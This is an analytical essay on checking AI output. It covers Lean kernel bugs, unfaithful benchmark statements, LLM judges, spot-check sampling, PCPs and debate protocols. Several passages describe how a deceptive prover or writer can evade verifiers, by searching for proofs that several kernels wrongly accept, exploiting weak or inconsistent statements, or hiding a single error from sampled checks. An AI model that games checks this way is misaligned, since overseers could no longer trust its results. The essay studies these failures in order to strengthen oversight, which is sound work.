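The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records that six days before fixing it, the developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hulin's bug did not affect users of comparator. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, including those two. Two of the five could let a false theorem pass comparator unless the user also ran an outside kernel such as nanoda. Later that month, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2 (2026-08-21)* (2026) described a further restriction on the type definitions that the kernel accepts.

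*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not just Lean.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. The argument is sound but weaker than it may appear. If two kernels had unrelated bugs, and each accepted one invalid proof in a thousand, a randomly chosen invalid proof would get past both about once in a million times. But a prover that is trying to cheat can search for an invalid proof that both kernels accept, so the protection depends on whether such a proof exists and how hard it is to find.

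The kernels must also be independent of one another. Lean now comes with five: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean, and two called con-leche and con-ron, which the manual describes as verified. The manual says that lean4lean's developers work independently, but Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". The July incident supports the Arena's description, since lean4lean contained a copy of the relevant code and had the same bug.

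The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test of proof checkers. In late November 2026 it tested 36 checkers, counting variants, on 97 invalid proofs and a larger number of valid ones. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs, as did nanoda and lean4lean. Nine checkers accepted between one and six invalid proofs each. Six checkers, some of them variants of the same program, accepted the same invalid proof, so kernels can miss the same error.

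A checker's perfect score on the test proofs is evidence only about known kinds of error. Anyone can download the proofs and repair a checker until it rejects them all. The next bug will probably be one the tests don't cover yet.

### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

Even a kernel without bugs would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, and the wrong statement can differ only slightly from the intended one. For example, by the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a highest and a lowest value. Here are three attempts to formalize the part about the highest value, where f is a continuous function on the interval from a to b.

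| Version | Formal statement, put into words | Is it provable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If a ≤ b, there is a point c in the interval such that, for every x in the interval, f(x) ≤ f(c) | Yes, and it is the intended theorem |
| 2 | If a ≤ b, then for every x in the interval there is a point c in the interval such that f(x) ≤ f(c) | Yes, by choosing c = x |
| 3 | The same as version 1, but without the condition a ≤ b | No, because it is false |

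Version 2 reorders the symbols of version 1 so that each x may have its own c, whereas version 1 requires a single c that works for every x. Choosing c = x makes version 2 trivial. Version 3 fails when a is greater than b, because the interval is then empty.

The kernel correctly accepts a proof of version 2. If version 2 is in the challenge file, comparator confirms that the solution proves exactly that statement. Version 2 is therefore a near-miss error that passes all four checks in the manual, and adding more kernels would not catch it. One clue to the error is that the proof never uses the continuity of f.

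Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of problem 124 in the Erdős problems database, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Informal answers from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia often had the same flaw.

### What an audit of Lean benchmarks found

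Developers test AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of problems, each with a formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote programs that search Lean statements for common mistakes and ran them on 13 released versions of these benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. The programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a proof that its conditions contradict each other.

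The most common kinds of finding come from how Lean handles arithmetic. Every operation in Lean has to return a value, so dividing by zero gives zero. Subtraction of natural numbers, which can't be negative, stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. To take an invented example, "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is true in ordinary arithmetic but false for natural numbers in Lean, because 2 − 3 = 0 and 2 is not 3. The audit found several statements in FormalMath and ProverBench whose meaning had changed in this way.

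The formal version of a CombiBench problem about the smallest period of a repeating sequence had conditions that nothing can meet. It required that no smaller number be a period, but "smaller number" included zero, and every sequence repeats after a shift of zero places. A prover can derive anything from an impossible condition, so it could "solve" the problem without doing any combinatorics.

The audit's main example of a missing hypothesis is less convincing. Exercise 3.8 in Axler's linear algebra textbook, as it appears in ProofNet, concerns a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The task is to show that some subspace U shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and that T maps U onto the whole range of T. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". The result holds without that hypothesis, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues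 call it essential. By the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space is a suitable U. The formal statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise. By contrast, leaving out a ≤ b in version 3 of the extreme value theorem makes the statement false.

Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings, so they don't show that nearly half of the 10,318 problems are faulty. For example, a program reports a subtraction whenever it can't prove that the result stays above zero, even though another part of the problem may guarantee it. When a language model screened the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of them as false alarms and kept all the confirmed errors. One problem can also produce several findings, and the total counts the same problem again in each copy of a benchmark, with miniF2F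 alone appearing in seven versions.

The 398 certified findings don't give an error rate either. Half of them, 199, are in ProverBench and concern the use of axioms. If a file declares a statement as an axiom, a prover can "prove" the statement by citing the axiom. This is a serious fault in a test, but it doesn't make the mathematics wrong. Only 79 findings across all the versions are counterexamples. The programs also can't detect a statement that is true and provable but differs from the one the author intended, such as version 2 of the extreme value theorem, so the real number of faulty statements could be lower or higher than these counts.

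Faulty statements distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but after the corrections one solved three and the other two. When the researchers tested provers on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired statements that were too weak, the scores fell.

### Checking that the statement means what it should

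Some tools find unfaithful statements using formal rules alone. A program that finds a counterexample to version 3 of the extreme value theorem, such as a = 1 and b = 0, shows that this version is false, and therefore unfaithful, without relying on a model's judgment. These tools rarely raise false alarms when they produce a certificate, but they accept every unfaithful statement that happens to be true.

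If a trusted formal statement already exists, Lean can also help compare a new one with it. The comparison must limit what the prover may use, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. Versions 1 and 2 are both theorems, so a prover can show that each implies the other by proving both. One way to limit the prover is to drop the assumption that f is continuous and compare only the conclusions. For example, the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals x everywhere except at 1, where it equals 0, gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it, so it has no highest value. The conclusion of version 1 fails for this function and that of version 2 holds, so the two conclusions are different. Someone still has to vouch for the trusted statement.

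When the only reference is a sentence in ordinary language, no formal rule can compare it with the formal statement, so a person or a language model has to read both. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six types of error in each, for a total of 552 questions. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were right. Its overall accuracy was 54.6%, which implies that it raised a false alarm on about half of the questions where the error was absent. About 15% of the questions concerned a real error. If the share were 5% and these rates held, only about one flag in twelve would be right.

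The models also did worst on some of the subtler errors. Each score combines recall with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.54 for wrong definitions, 0.33 for errors in quantifiers (the kind that separates version 2 from version 1), and 0.15 for errors in translating the goal or the conditions. Newer models may do better, but this test doesn't cover them.

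One objection to such a judge is that it brings back the reliance on fallible judgement that Lean was supposed to remove. If one language model writes the formal statement and another approves it, the kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes that statement. Whether the result answers the original question depends on the second model's judgement, and both models may misread the question in the same way. The second model's approval therefore does not guarantee that the statement matches the question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues accordingly use the judge to choose which statements a person should read first, and leave the final decision to that person.

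Lean still leaves a reviewer much less to check. A reviewer who trusts the kernels can skip the proof, however long it is, and read only the statement and the definitions it depends on. For the extreme value theorem, that is a few lines. For a research result, it can include a long chain of definitions from several libraries. Special notation can also make a statement misleading, but some of the outside kernels can print it in a raw form that such notation doesn't affect.

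Reading the challenge file is not always enough, because some challenges leave a definition for the prover to fill in. In an example from Reservoir, the challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The prover must define an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. A prover can define the answer as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. The proof is valid, the statement matches the challenge, and comparator accepts both. For such challenges, the documentation requires another verifier, possibly a person, to look at the prover's definition.

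## Can a check be too fine?

Small units do no harm in Lean, because the kernel doesn't reject valid inferences by chance and every inference comes with a formal statement of what it depends on. An LLM judge reading ordinary prose has neither advantage. With smaller units, it has more chances to reject something correct, and it may see each unit without the context needed to understand it. It can also miss errors that span several units.

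### A 1% false alarm rate over 200 steps

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, and the operator rejects any answer with a flagged step. A correct answer passes only if the judge passes all of its steps. If the judge's mistakes are independent, f is the false alarm rate per step and n is the number of steps, then

share of correct answers rejected = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a judge independently flags each correct step with a 1% probability, and any flag rejects the whole answer, it will reject a correct 200-step answer about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99^200). To reject only 5% of these answers, the judge could flag no more than about one correct step in 3,900.

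A rejection by this judge is also very weak evidence of an error. If one of the 200 steps is wrong and the judge has a 50% chance of catching it, the operator rejects the answer 93% of the time, mostly because of false alarms on other steps.

In practice the judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads a writer's notation may flag many steps in one answer and none in the next. Correct answers still receive two false alarms on average, but fewer answers receive any. If the judge flags 0.1% of the steps in half of the answers and 1.9% in the other half, the operator rejects 58% of correct answers instead of 87%. The figure would be 1% if the judge flagged either every step in an answer or none, and 100% if it flagged exactly two steps in every answer. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate per step how many correct answers the check will reject, and has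 to run it on whole answers that are known to be correct.

### Splitting a text into single claims

*FActScore* (2023), an influential early example of fact-checking in small units, splits a model's answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. It then compares each fact with a chosen knowledge source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports, so an answer with 18 supported facts out of 20 scores 90%. A model can raise its score by writing less, because the score doesn't count omissions. *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out that the method also gives every fact equal weight and assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports it.

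Splitting a claim into parts can expose an error that a judge of the whole claim would miss. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes three-part claims in which the evidence strongly supports two parts and contradicts the third. When a model judges the whole claim, the support may outweigh the contradiction. Checking each part separately reveals the contradiction, but the claim is rejected only if the rule for combining verdicts treats one refuted part as enough to refute the whole. The paper describes its rule both as this strict rule and as a majority vote, which would accept the claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a similar failure in a system that left compound claims whole and accepted them on partial evidence.

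Even so, splitting claims does not reliably improve accuracy. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller, specialised checkers. It also made checking cost two to four times as much.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) investigated why the results vary so much. They combined three splitting methods with several checkers and measured balanced accuracy on single claims from Wikipedia and on longer answers by ChatGPT. VeriScore's method made the fewest pieces, and FActScore's made the most, averaging 3.9 per claim and 8.7 per answer.

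| Checker and material | Not split | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, single claims | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck, single claims | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

The finest splitting slightly helped AlignScore, the weakest checker, but it cost MiniCheck nine points on single claims and GPT-4o-mini seven on longer answers. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off:

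gain from splitting = A(pieces) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A is the checker's accuracy on text of a given complexity, e is the chance that a single search for evidence misleads it, and E is the combined chance of error from the splitting and the extra searches. A weak checker gains a lot from simpler text, but a strong one gains less, so the extra errors can outweigh the benefit. Hu and colleagues did not measure e and E, so the formula is an untested explanation of the pattern.

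Their best evidence comes from varying the number of pieces directly. They made texts by joining one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers, then had GPT-4o split each text into a set number of pieces. For single sentences, the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

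Hu and colleagues also read cases in which splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Some pieces had lost a "because" or a "but" that connected them to the rest, or contained a pronoun that no longer referred to anything. Others repeated each other or changed the meaning of the original. When a model looked for and corrected these faults before the check, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with FActScore's method rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy without splitting. Much of the loss therefore came from careless splitting rather than from the small size of the pieces.

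The rule for combining scores also matters. Hu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the scores and accept the text if the result is above 0.5, so that one mistaken low score doesn't cause the whole text to be rejected. This limits the build-up of false alarms, but it also makes a single error easier to miss in a long text. If one piece scores 0.2 and the others 0.95, the mean is 0.49 with four pieces and 0.69 with ten, so the checker would reject the shorter text and accept the longer one.

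### Matching the pieces to the checker and the evidence

The size of piece that works best depends on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) merged single facts into larger claims and measured each checker's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was most confident about claims containing one fact, while a 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained for this task was most confident about claims containing four.

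They then trained a small network to decide when to split a claim, rewarding it when the checker became more confident. On claims of two or four facts from the search engine Perplexity, the trained method was on average 12 percentage points more accurate than fixed methods of splitting. Lu and colleagues write that accuracy hardly improved on claims from ChatGPT, but in their results it sometimes fell. On four-fact claims with retrieved evidence, the trained method was right 65% of the time, compared with 81% to 89% for the fixed methods, although its confidence was the highest. An operator tuning the size of the pieces therefore needs correct labels to tune against.

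A smaller piece may also need different evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), giving each part of a claim its own evidence raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset, while repeating the whole claim's evidence for each part made almost no difference. On another dataset, splitting claims without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07. Irrelevant pieces can also do harm. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered performance, mainly because some questions were about side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the central point.

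### Every part true, the whole misleading

Here is an invented sentence: "The bridge reopened in March after a safety inspection, and in April two people died on it." A claim splitter would list three facts: the bridge reopened in March, an inspection came first, and two people died on the bridge in April. Suppose all three are true, but a drunk driver killed both people. Many readers would conclude that the inspectors had missed a fault. None of the three facts includes that conclusion, so a checker can confirm each one and accept the sentence.

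If the writer had added "because of a fault that the inspectors missed", a careful splitter would list the cause as a fourth fact, and the check would refute it. The original sentence only implies this cause, so the splitter has nothing to list. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, treats this as a limit of those methods, because a logically sound claim can still mislead. Splitting can lose what a claim implies even when it preserves the claim's truth, and the survey found no published criterion for when it preserves truth. Arithmetic claims are easier to check. VeriFin, a system that tests financial claims against filed data with a logic solver, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

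*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) calls texts like the bridge sentence "montage lies" and proposes a score that also accounts for how the facts relate to one another. Judging the sentence as a whole might not be enough. The judge would also need to know how the two people died and be instructed to consider what a reader is likely to infer.

### A unit of adjustable size

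*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the operator choose the unit to check, which can be a single statement or a block of related statements, such as a paragraph. The method treats a solution as a graph, with arrows from each statement to the statements that depend on it. A language model checks premises before conclusions and stops at the first error. The operator also decides whether the model sees only the direct premises of each unit or everything it has already accepted.

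Checking one statement at a time worked very well for arithmetic. In one test, a program took up to eight four-digit numbers and repeatedly added neighbouring pairs until one number was left. In about half of the cases, it then changed a digit in one of the sums. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions, and each can be checked without looking at the others. On the measure that ProcessBench uses, the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it checked all the additions in one pass and 98.1 when it checked them one at a time. A score of 98.1 requires passing at least 96% of the fully correct cases. If the model's mistakes were independent, it wrongly flagged at most about one correct addition in 700, so false alarms had little chance to accumulate.

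For ProcessBench solutions written in ordinary language, Fang and colleagues used paragraphs as units and showed the model all the earlier paragraphs, because picking out the exact premises of a step in prose is unreliable. They compared this with a single pass over the whole solution, using six models and three sets of problems. Checking by paragraph located more errors in all 18 comparisons, but it also rejected more correct solutions in 10 of them. These are some of the results on olympiad problems:

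| Model | Correct solutions rejected: one pass | Correct solutions rejected: by paragraph | First error located: one pass | First error located: by paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 25.1% | 25.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 22.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.5% | 16.0% | 33.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 35.4% | 30.9% | 57.0% |

The combined score rose in all but one comparison, where it stayed the same. But it weights correct and flawed solutions equally, which may not suit an operator who receives mostly correct ones. In a batch of 100 solutions, 5 of them flawed, switching Llama to paragraphs would locate about one more error but reject about 24 more correct solutions.

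### A definition with a phrase missing

Dividing a text into pieces can isolate a mistake in the wording, but an omission leaves no piece to examine. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, included omissions in a test using 4,618 definitions from an international standard. A program made one faulty version of each definition, deleting a phrase from 2,678 and replacing words with related ones in the other 1,940. Models then judged whether each definition was correct.

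| Model | Correct definitions rejected | Rejected after a deletion | Rejected after a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 25.4% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 66.8% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 83.7% | 94.4% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 67.1% | 87.2% | 96.0% |

Every model caught deletions less often than replacements. Most of the detection rates are high only because the models rejected nearly everything. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 94.4% of the definitions with a deletion, only 11 points more than its rejection rate for correct definitions. For Opus 4.6, the difference was 23 points for deletions and 58 for replacements. These differences are rough because the rate for correct definitions covers the whole set, not just the correct definitions that were altered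 to make each group.

Some models supplied the missing phrase themselves. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive "until a failure occurs in a primary element", and the faulty version left out "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 with reasoning wrote that the spare takes over when the primary element fails, then accepted the faulty definition. Opus 4.6 did the same with demand paging, a way of managing computer memory, when the definition left out where the data goes. Naik and colleagues also saw judges fill gaps in proofs.

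All six models accepted 69 of the faulty definitions, 62 of which had a deletion. A program chose what to delete, so a few of the shortened definitions may be good enough for most readers. Ejaz and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes gap-filling worse, because in 78 cases both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one of the other models rejected. This is weak evidence, since the other models also rejected most of the correct definitions.

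This experiment didn't vary the unit, but checking the definitions phrase by phrase could hardly have helped, because every remaining phrase was right. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) did vary the unit. Judges compared answers with a reference answer and labelled them supported, partially supported or unsupported, as in citation checking. In the ASQA dataset, half of the answers were exact copies of the reference and the other half covered only part of it. The table shows how often the judges correctly labelled the incomplete answers as partially supported.

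| Judge | Splits the answer into claims | Judges the answer whole | Splits the reference into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

A judge that splits the answer can confirm every claim in it and still miss what the answer leaves out. Splitting the reference gives the judge a list of what the answer should contain, so it can check for each omission. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than judging the answer whole. Part of the difference between the first two columns could come from the instructions, because the main prompt for splitting the answer didn't mention completeness. For Opus 4.6, however, splitting the answer still performed worse than judging it whole, even with a reworded prompt that mentioned completeness.

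When the answer stated a common misconception, splitting the answer did at least as well as judging it whole. It also did slightly better on 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand using a looser standard for completeness. When models wrote answers that were meant to be complete, the judge that split the reference flagged most of them as incomplete. Splitting the reference is therefore useful mainly when any missing content counts as an error, and it requires a reference answer.

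### Checking every third step

Developers also use step checkers while a model is still writing, to choose which of several attempts it should continue. Checking after every step may then be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues tested this with Variable Granularity Search, in which a parameter g sets how many steps the model writes between checks. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The checker scores a group of partial solutions, and the search keeps the best few.
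2. The model extends each of these by g − 1 steps.
3. The model writes several alternative next steps for each one, and these form the next group.

When g is 1, the second stage disappears and the method becomes beam search, which discards weak attempts after every step. When g equals the length of a full solution, the method becomes best-of-N, in which the model writes N complete solutions and the checker picks one.

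In one checker's results, more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the scoring range. Chen and colleagues conclude that many of the checks were redundant. But a score can also barely change because the checker missed a mistake.

The best value of g depended on the model that wrote the solutions. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote them and a 1.5-billion-parameter model checked them, g = 3 gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500, about four points above the best result for g = 1. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B, which had no special training in mathematics, did best with g = 1. The effect of difficulty is less clear. Harder MATH problems needed more frequent checks, but on the AIME problems, which are harder still, less frequent checks tended to do better given enough computing power.

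Chen and colleagues also used a separate set of problems to choose g for each difficulty level. With 64 attempts per problem, this gave 90.1% correct answers using about half the computation of beam search, which gave 87.0%. Most of the reduction came from writing fewer steps that the search later discarded, not from checking less. If the model writes four alternatives each time, it writes four steps for every step of progress when g is 1, but only two when g is 3. Changing g therefore changes both how the search explores and how often the checker runs, and either could explain the gain in accuracy.

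All of these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the task was to choose an answer, not to certify one. If a checker wrongly lowers every attempt's score by the same amount, the search still picks the same attempt, so false alarms need not add up as they do when a single flag rejects an answer. The attempt with the best score may also be wrong. The success of g = 3 therefore doesn't justify checking only every third step of an answer that nobody else will inspect.

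### Finer marks for the same piece of work

A judge can use a finer marking scale without checking smaller units. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of complete agent runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An ordinary judge gives each run the most probable mark. Their method instead averages all possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to a mark of 5 and 40% to a mark of 4, the score is 4.6.

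As the number of scoring levels rose to 20, the share of pairs in which the successful run outscored the failed one rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. A finer scale preserves small differences that rounding would remove, though Kwok and colleagues note that it gives the judge no new information about the run. The ordinary judge gave both runs the same score in 26.7% of comparisons, while the averaged scores never tied.

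In one pair, both runs had sped up a slow database query, but only one had checked on the real database that the new query returned the same results. Over 100 repeated comparisons, a judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct run 12 times and tied them 88 times. Averaging the marks on the same scale gave 69 right choices and 31 wrong ones, and using 20 levels gave 77 and 23. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have given about 56 right choices, so the finer scores contained useful information, but they also turned some ties into mistakes.

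Kwok and colleagues also scored each whole run on three separate criteria: whether it met the requirements, whether the output had the right format, and whether the logs showed signs of failure. Each criterion alone ranked between 75.2% and 76.4% of pairs correctly, and together they ranked 78.3% correctly.

An operator certifying a single run still has to choose a passing score, and a finer scale only lets the operator set it more precisely. A judge that did not detect the missing database check would have no basis for scoring that run lower on any scale.

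## How many places must a checker look at?

A checker can only catch an error in a unit it opens. Opening every unit costs money, so operators often check a random sample. The result then depends on whether the sample includes an error.

Suppose that a share ε of the units is wrong and the checker opens q units at random. Each pick avoids the errors with probability 1 − ε, so all q picks avoid them with probability (1 − ε)^q. If the checker recognises every wrong unit it opens, then

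chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − ε)^q

### Ten bad steps or one

If 10 steps in a 200-step argument are bad, the fraction of bad steps, ε, is 5%, and 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding an error. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/ε checks. Both figures allow for the checker picking the same step twice. A checker that never repeats a step needs only 51 checks in this example, and the table assumes sampling without repeats.

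| Bad steps among 200 | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 51 |
| 5 | 41% | 90 |
| 2 | 19% | 155 |
| 1 | 10% | 190 |

With a single bad step, the chance of finding it equals the share of steps that the checker opens, so sampling saves almost nothing.

A checker with imperfect judgement must check more steps. If it recognises only half of the bad steps it checks, ε/2 replaces ε in the formula, and finding at least one of ten bad steps takes 119 checks instead of 59. If only one step is bad, the checker will miss it half the time even if it checks all 200. Each extra check also adds another chance of a false alarm.

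One error is enough to reject an argument, but in a batch of separate outputs, each error has to be found separately. If the operator checks one pull request in five, bugs in the other four fifths go unfound, so recall can't exceed 20%. When errors are rare, finding even one takes many checks. In the audit of biomedical papers, about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, so someone sampling references at random would have to check about 72,000 for a 95% chance of finding a fabricated one.

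### Why cleverer sampling does not help

Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies what an algorithm can determine about a huge object by looking at only a few places in it. A property tester must accept every object that has a given property and reject, with high probability, every object that is "ε-far" from having it. An object is ε-far if at least a fraction ε of it would have to change for it to have the property. For many properties, the number of places the tester must look at depends on ε and not on the size of the object. For example, if 5% of the steps are wrong, 59 checks work as well for two million steps as for 200.

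The tester's guarantee doesn't cover objects that are almost right, because finding rare errors can take many looks. Suppose we spoil a fraction ε of the steps in a correct argument, chosen at random. Until the checker reads a spoiled step, everything it has read matches the correct version, so it has no clue where to look next. Each look has probability ε of hitting a spoiled step, so q looks succeed with probability at most qε, whatever rule the checker uses to choose them. A 50% chance of success therefore takes at least 1/(2ε) looks, which is 100 looks if one step in 200 is spoiled.

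Near misses are the worst case for spot checks because ε is as small as it can be. A 200-step argument with one bad step agrees with a correct one in the other 199 places. Real errors don't fall at random, so a checker can do better by looking first where they tend to occur. But this takes knowledge from outside the sample, and a writer who wants to deceive the checker can put the error somewhere else.

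### Conclusions that survive a few errors

Spot checks work well when a few errors can't change the conclusion. Suppose a model reads 200 studies and reports that a majority, 140, support a drug. If there is really no majority, the model must have misread at least 40 studies, or 20%. Fourteen random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these misreadings. If the model misread only a few studies, the checks may miss those errors, but the conclusion still holds.

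Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How to Avoid Debate*. An AI system carries out a long computation that relies on many answers from a black box, such as human judgement or the web, and a much weaker verifier checks the result. If the result can change only when more than a share ε of the answers are wrong, the verifier needs to look up only about 1/ε answers in the most efficient version of the method. The system must also use a cryptographic protocol to prove that it asked the right questions. The most efficient version is secure only against cheats with limited computing power.

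No such method works for every computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Intuitively, if the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer can help some tasks tolerate errors, but a mathematical proof in which every step is necessary fails if any step is wrong.

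### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

In the early 1990s, computer scientists found a way around the limit of 1/ε looks. They changed the format of the proof, rather than the sampling method, so that a proof of a false claim cannot have just a single error. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur’s Proof of the PCP Theorem*, explain that in this format, called a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), any purported proof of a false statement is "evidently wrong".

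A checker reads a few randomly chosen bits of such a proof, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof of a true statement. Johan Håstad reduced the number of bits to three, and a false statement then passes just over half the time. Five independent checks, or 15 bits in all, would let a false statement through about 3% of the time.

*The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2005) gives a simpler way to build these proofs. In a toy version, somebody claims to have coloured each of nine dots in a ring black or white so that no two neighbours match. This is impossible because nine is odd, but a colouring can break the rule in just one place. A checker that compares one random pair of neighbours then has a one in nine chance of finding the clash.

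Now suppose the writer must provide a longer proof that records three colours for each dot, its own and those of its two neighbours. The checker picks a random dot and the dot three places further round, and reads both entries. These cover six dots in a row, and the checker accepts only if the colours of all six alternate, which requires the two chosen dots to have opposite colours.

Steps of three places divide the ring into three triangles of dots. With only two colours, the three dots of a triangle can't all differ, so at least one of the three comparisons in each triangle fails. Whatever the writer records, at least three of the nine possible comparisons therefore fail, and the chance of exposing the false claim in one try rises from one in nine to at least one in three. Lying about a neighbour's colour doesn't help, because the lie itself produces a clash.

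Dinur does this for large networks of rules. Each entry contains a point's own value and the values claimed for nearby points. This makes the entries longer, so a second operation rewrites them with a small, fixed set of symbols. That loses some of the gain, but each round still at least doubles the share of rules that any proof of a false claim must break, until that share reaches a fixed ceiling. With 1,000 rules, the share may start at one in 1,000, and ten rounds are enough to reach the ceiling. Each round also multiplies the length of the proof by a constant factor.

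Ordinary documents lack this structure. Each colour in the ring appears in several entries, and a formal rule determines which combinations are allowed, whereas a wrong citation in a report usually leaves every other citation unchanged. Repeating each claim in many places would not help, because no formal rule determines whether a source supports a claim. A judge has to decide that for each source. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem behind these proofs is false for computations that rely on a black box such as human judgement.

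Code is a mixed case because whether a program produced a certain output is a formal question, but deciding whether that output is what the user wanted takes judgement. For the formal part, Chen, Kalai and Xi write that related methods for proving such computations are already in wide use. A Lean proof is completely formal, so a program could convert it to this format, but it is usually practical for the kernel to check every step anyway.

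### An opponent who points to the error

A judge doesn't have to search at random if somebody else can find the error. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, one AI model writes a complete argument. A second model looks for a mistake and names a step, and the judge checks only that step. If a 200-step argument has one bad step and the second model finds it, the judge makes one check instead of 190. For the invented sentence about Greenberg, the second model would point to "exposes" in the sentence and "may" in the paper, and the judge would only compare the two.

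The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest model. The honest model needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest model has unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge must read. They represent the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. The first model writes down the output of every gate, and the second gives the address of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the address, then the gate's output and its two inputs:

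bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

For a million gates, that is about 23 bits, nearly all of which are the address. The formula from Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives about 43 bits for a trillion gates, so the number grows very slowly with the size of the circuit. They write that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is, but this is too optimistic because their formula depends on circuit size.

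Both results depend on strong assumptions. The 2026 result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it does not show whether real language models can do as well. The 2023 result requires the honest model to write out an argument that people could verify if they read all of it. The models must also predict very accurately what a human judge would say about any step. The judge never sees an error that the opponent overlooks.

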